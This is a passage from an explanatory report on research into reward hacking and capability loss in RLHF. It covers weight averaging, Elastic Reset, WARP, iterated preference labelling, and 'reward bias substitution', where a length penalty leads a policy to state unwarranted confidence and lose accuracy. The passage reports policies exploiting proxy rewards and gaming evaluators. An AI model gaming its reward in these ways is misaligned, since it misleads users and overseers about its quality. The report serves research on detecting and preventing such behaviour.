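Each value of α gives a different model, so a developer can trace the trade-off between reward and ability from a single training run. The main experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, an early open model, trained on HH-RLHF by repeatedly fine-tuning it on the best of 32 responses. Reading comprehension and translation got worse as the reward rose, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

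Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, training only small adapters, and imitation of the original model. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. In a separate test with PPO, it also beat KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. PPO collapsed when the penalty was below 0.05, so the comparison covers a fairly narrow range of penalties. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF preserved reading comprehension better than averaging did, but it preserved common sense and translation less well, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data.

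These trade-off curves use the proxy reward, so they can't show whether averaging lowered real quality or removed some hacking. Lin and colleagues measured quality separately for a variant that uses a different α for each group of layers. They applied it to two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models trained with DPO and had GPT-4 compare the models' responses with its own.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
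|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| With layer-wise averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

The gains are small, and neither change in win rate exceeds the sampling error, but quality didn't visibly drop. Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which by the formula above would keep only a fifth of the change from RLHF. That is surprising for a model whose win rate didn't fall, and it is a reason to test several values when using the method.

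It is less clear why averaging works. Lin and colleagues analysed a simplified classifier and found that averaging helps most when two models perform similar tasks using different features, because those features are less likely to fail together. Ensembles are useful for the same reason when their members' errors are independent. Averaging only the first third of OpenLLaMA's layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores, as the theory predicts for early layers, which are more general-purpose.

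Other methods change the weights during training. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) keeps a running average of the policy's weights. It periodically replaces the policy with that average, then resets the average to the initial model, while keeping the value function. The paper reports less drift than a KL penalty alone, with equal or higher reward. Lower drift is not direct evidence of retained ability, as the earlier comparisons of KL and forgetting showed.

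*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) merges policy weights at three stages to improve the trade-off between reward and KL. One stage moves the trained policy partway back towards its initial weights, much like Lin and colleagues' averaging. A later study of repeated RLHF tested that stage separately.

### Collecting fresh preference labels

Unlike these methods, iterated RLHF gives the reward model new information. It collects preferences on the current policy's responses, retrains the reward model and optimises the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds in a gold-reward experiment. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts.

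In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the fine-tuned model. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. However, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best. This gives the reward model four times as much data by the end, so part of the benefit may come from quantity. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, which suggests that the first round's 1,000 labels were a weak starting point. However, using only the newest labels also prevented the collapse without increasing the amount of training data, so labels on the policy's current responses seem to help in themselves.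 A direct test would compare the pooled labels with the same number of labels collected only from the original policy.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone, and averaging their weights did about as well. Ensembles and worst-case optimisation improved considerably with 160-million-parameter models but still only approached the results from pooled data. This fits the earlier argument about shared errors, since combining old models can't add an example that none of them was trained on.

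The starting policy also mattered, and restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was the most reliable option. Runs that continued from the latest policy carried its exploits and loss of randomness into the next round, and they failed to recover after overoptimising in the second round. Results with WARP's interpolation step improved steadily over the rounds, but the step couldn't recover the worst runs. A better reward model can stop rewarding an exploit, but the policy may already be too uniform to produce many alternatives.

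New labels help only if they are accurate. The gold model labelled consistently in this experiment, whereas the human raters in Wen and colleagues' study misjudged more answers after RLHF than before it. Another round of labels from such raters could train the same mistakes into the new reward model.

### Which measurements support each method

| Method | Reward | Independent quality | Retained ability |
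|---|---|---|---|
| PAR | Proxy score | Machine judges and a small human check | Not measured |
| Reference resets | Proxy score | Gold reward | Not in the main experiments |
| Gradient regularisation | Proxy score | Machine judge and verified maths | Not on other tasks in the main experiments |
| Weight averaging | Proxy score | GPT-4 win rate, layer-wise version only | Reading, common sense and translation |
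| Iterated RLHF | Proxy score | Gold reward | Not in the main experiments |

The best-supported methods against hacking and the best-supported method against forgetting come from different studies, and none of them tested the two together. Combining them seems reasonable, since weight averaging can be applied after almost any training run. But averaging a hacked policy with a sound one may still produce a policy that hacks, and a policy trained on a safer reward may lose different abilities, so the combination needs to be tested directly.

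### When a repair moves the problem elsewhere

If a reward model favours long answers, a developer might subtract points for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that this can make the policy exploit something else. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback, subtracting w points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran four seeds for each value of w.

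| | No length penalty | w = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA asks factual questions without answer options. The AUROC here measures how well the model's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. The length penalty worked as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. MMLU scores didn't change, so testing knowledge only with multiple-choice questions would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the damage.

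Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They argue that phrases such as "I'm not certain" add length, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Under a length penalty, dropping these phrases therefore raises the reward in two ways. This may not account for the whole fall in accuracy, because shorter answers might also leave out useful working. Asking the original model for equally short answers would help separate the two explanations.

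Preference benchmarks can't reliably detect when a repair to a reward model substitutes one bias for another. They score a fixed set of responses, while training moves the policy towards responses that may not be in the set. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a repaired reward model can have the same benchmark results in four cases with different reference models, even if the benchmark includes the true reward. The repair succeeds in one case, improves quality but introduces a new bias in another, substitutes one bias for another in a third, and overcorrects and lowers quality in the last.

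They also retested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. Across the pooled AlpacaEval responses, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlation affects its choices. With one reward model, selecting answers this way lowered GSM8K accuracy by 3.6 points. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the ODIN run produced the longest answers even though its reward was designed to ignore length.

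To detect a substitution, evaluators need to optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the repaired reward, then compare the two policies' own responses. A short training run or best-of-N is enough for a first test. They should measure true quality as accurately as they can, along with features that the repair didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and repeating the test with a second, unrelated reference model. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the quality of the policy's own responses improved, but didn't report what happened to the other features.

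This procedure can find changes only in features someone has chosen to measure. Reading the responses whose reward rose most can suggest other features to measure, because a new exploit is most likely to appear in those responses first.
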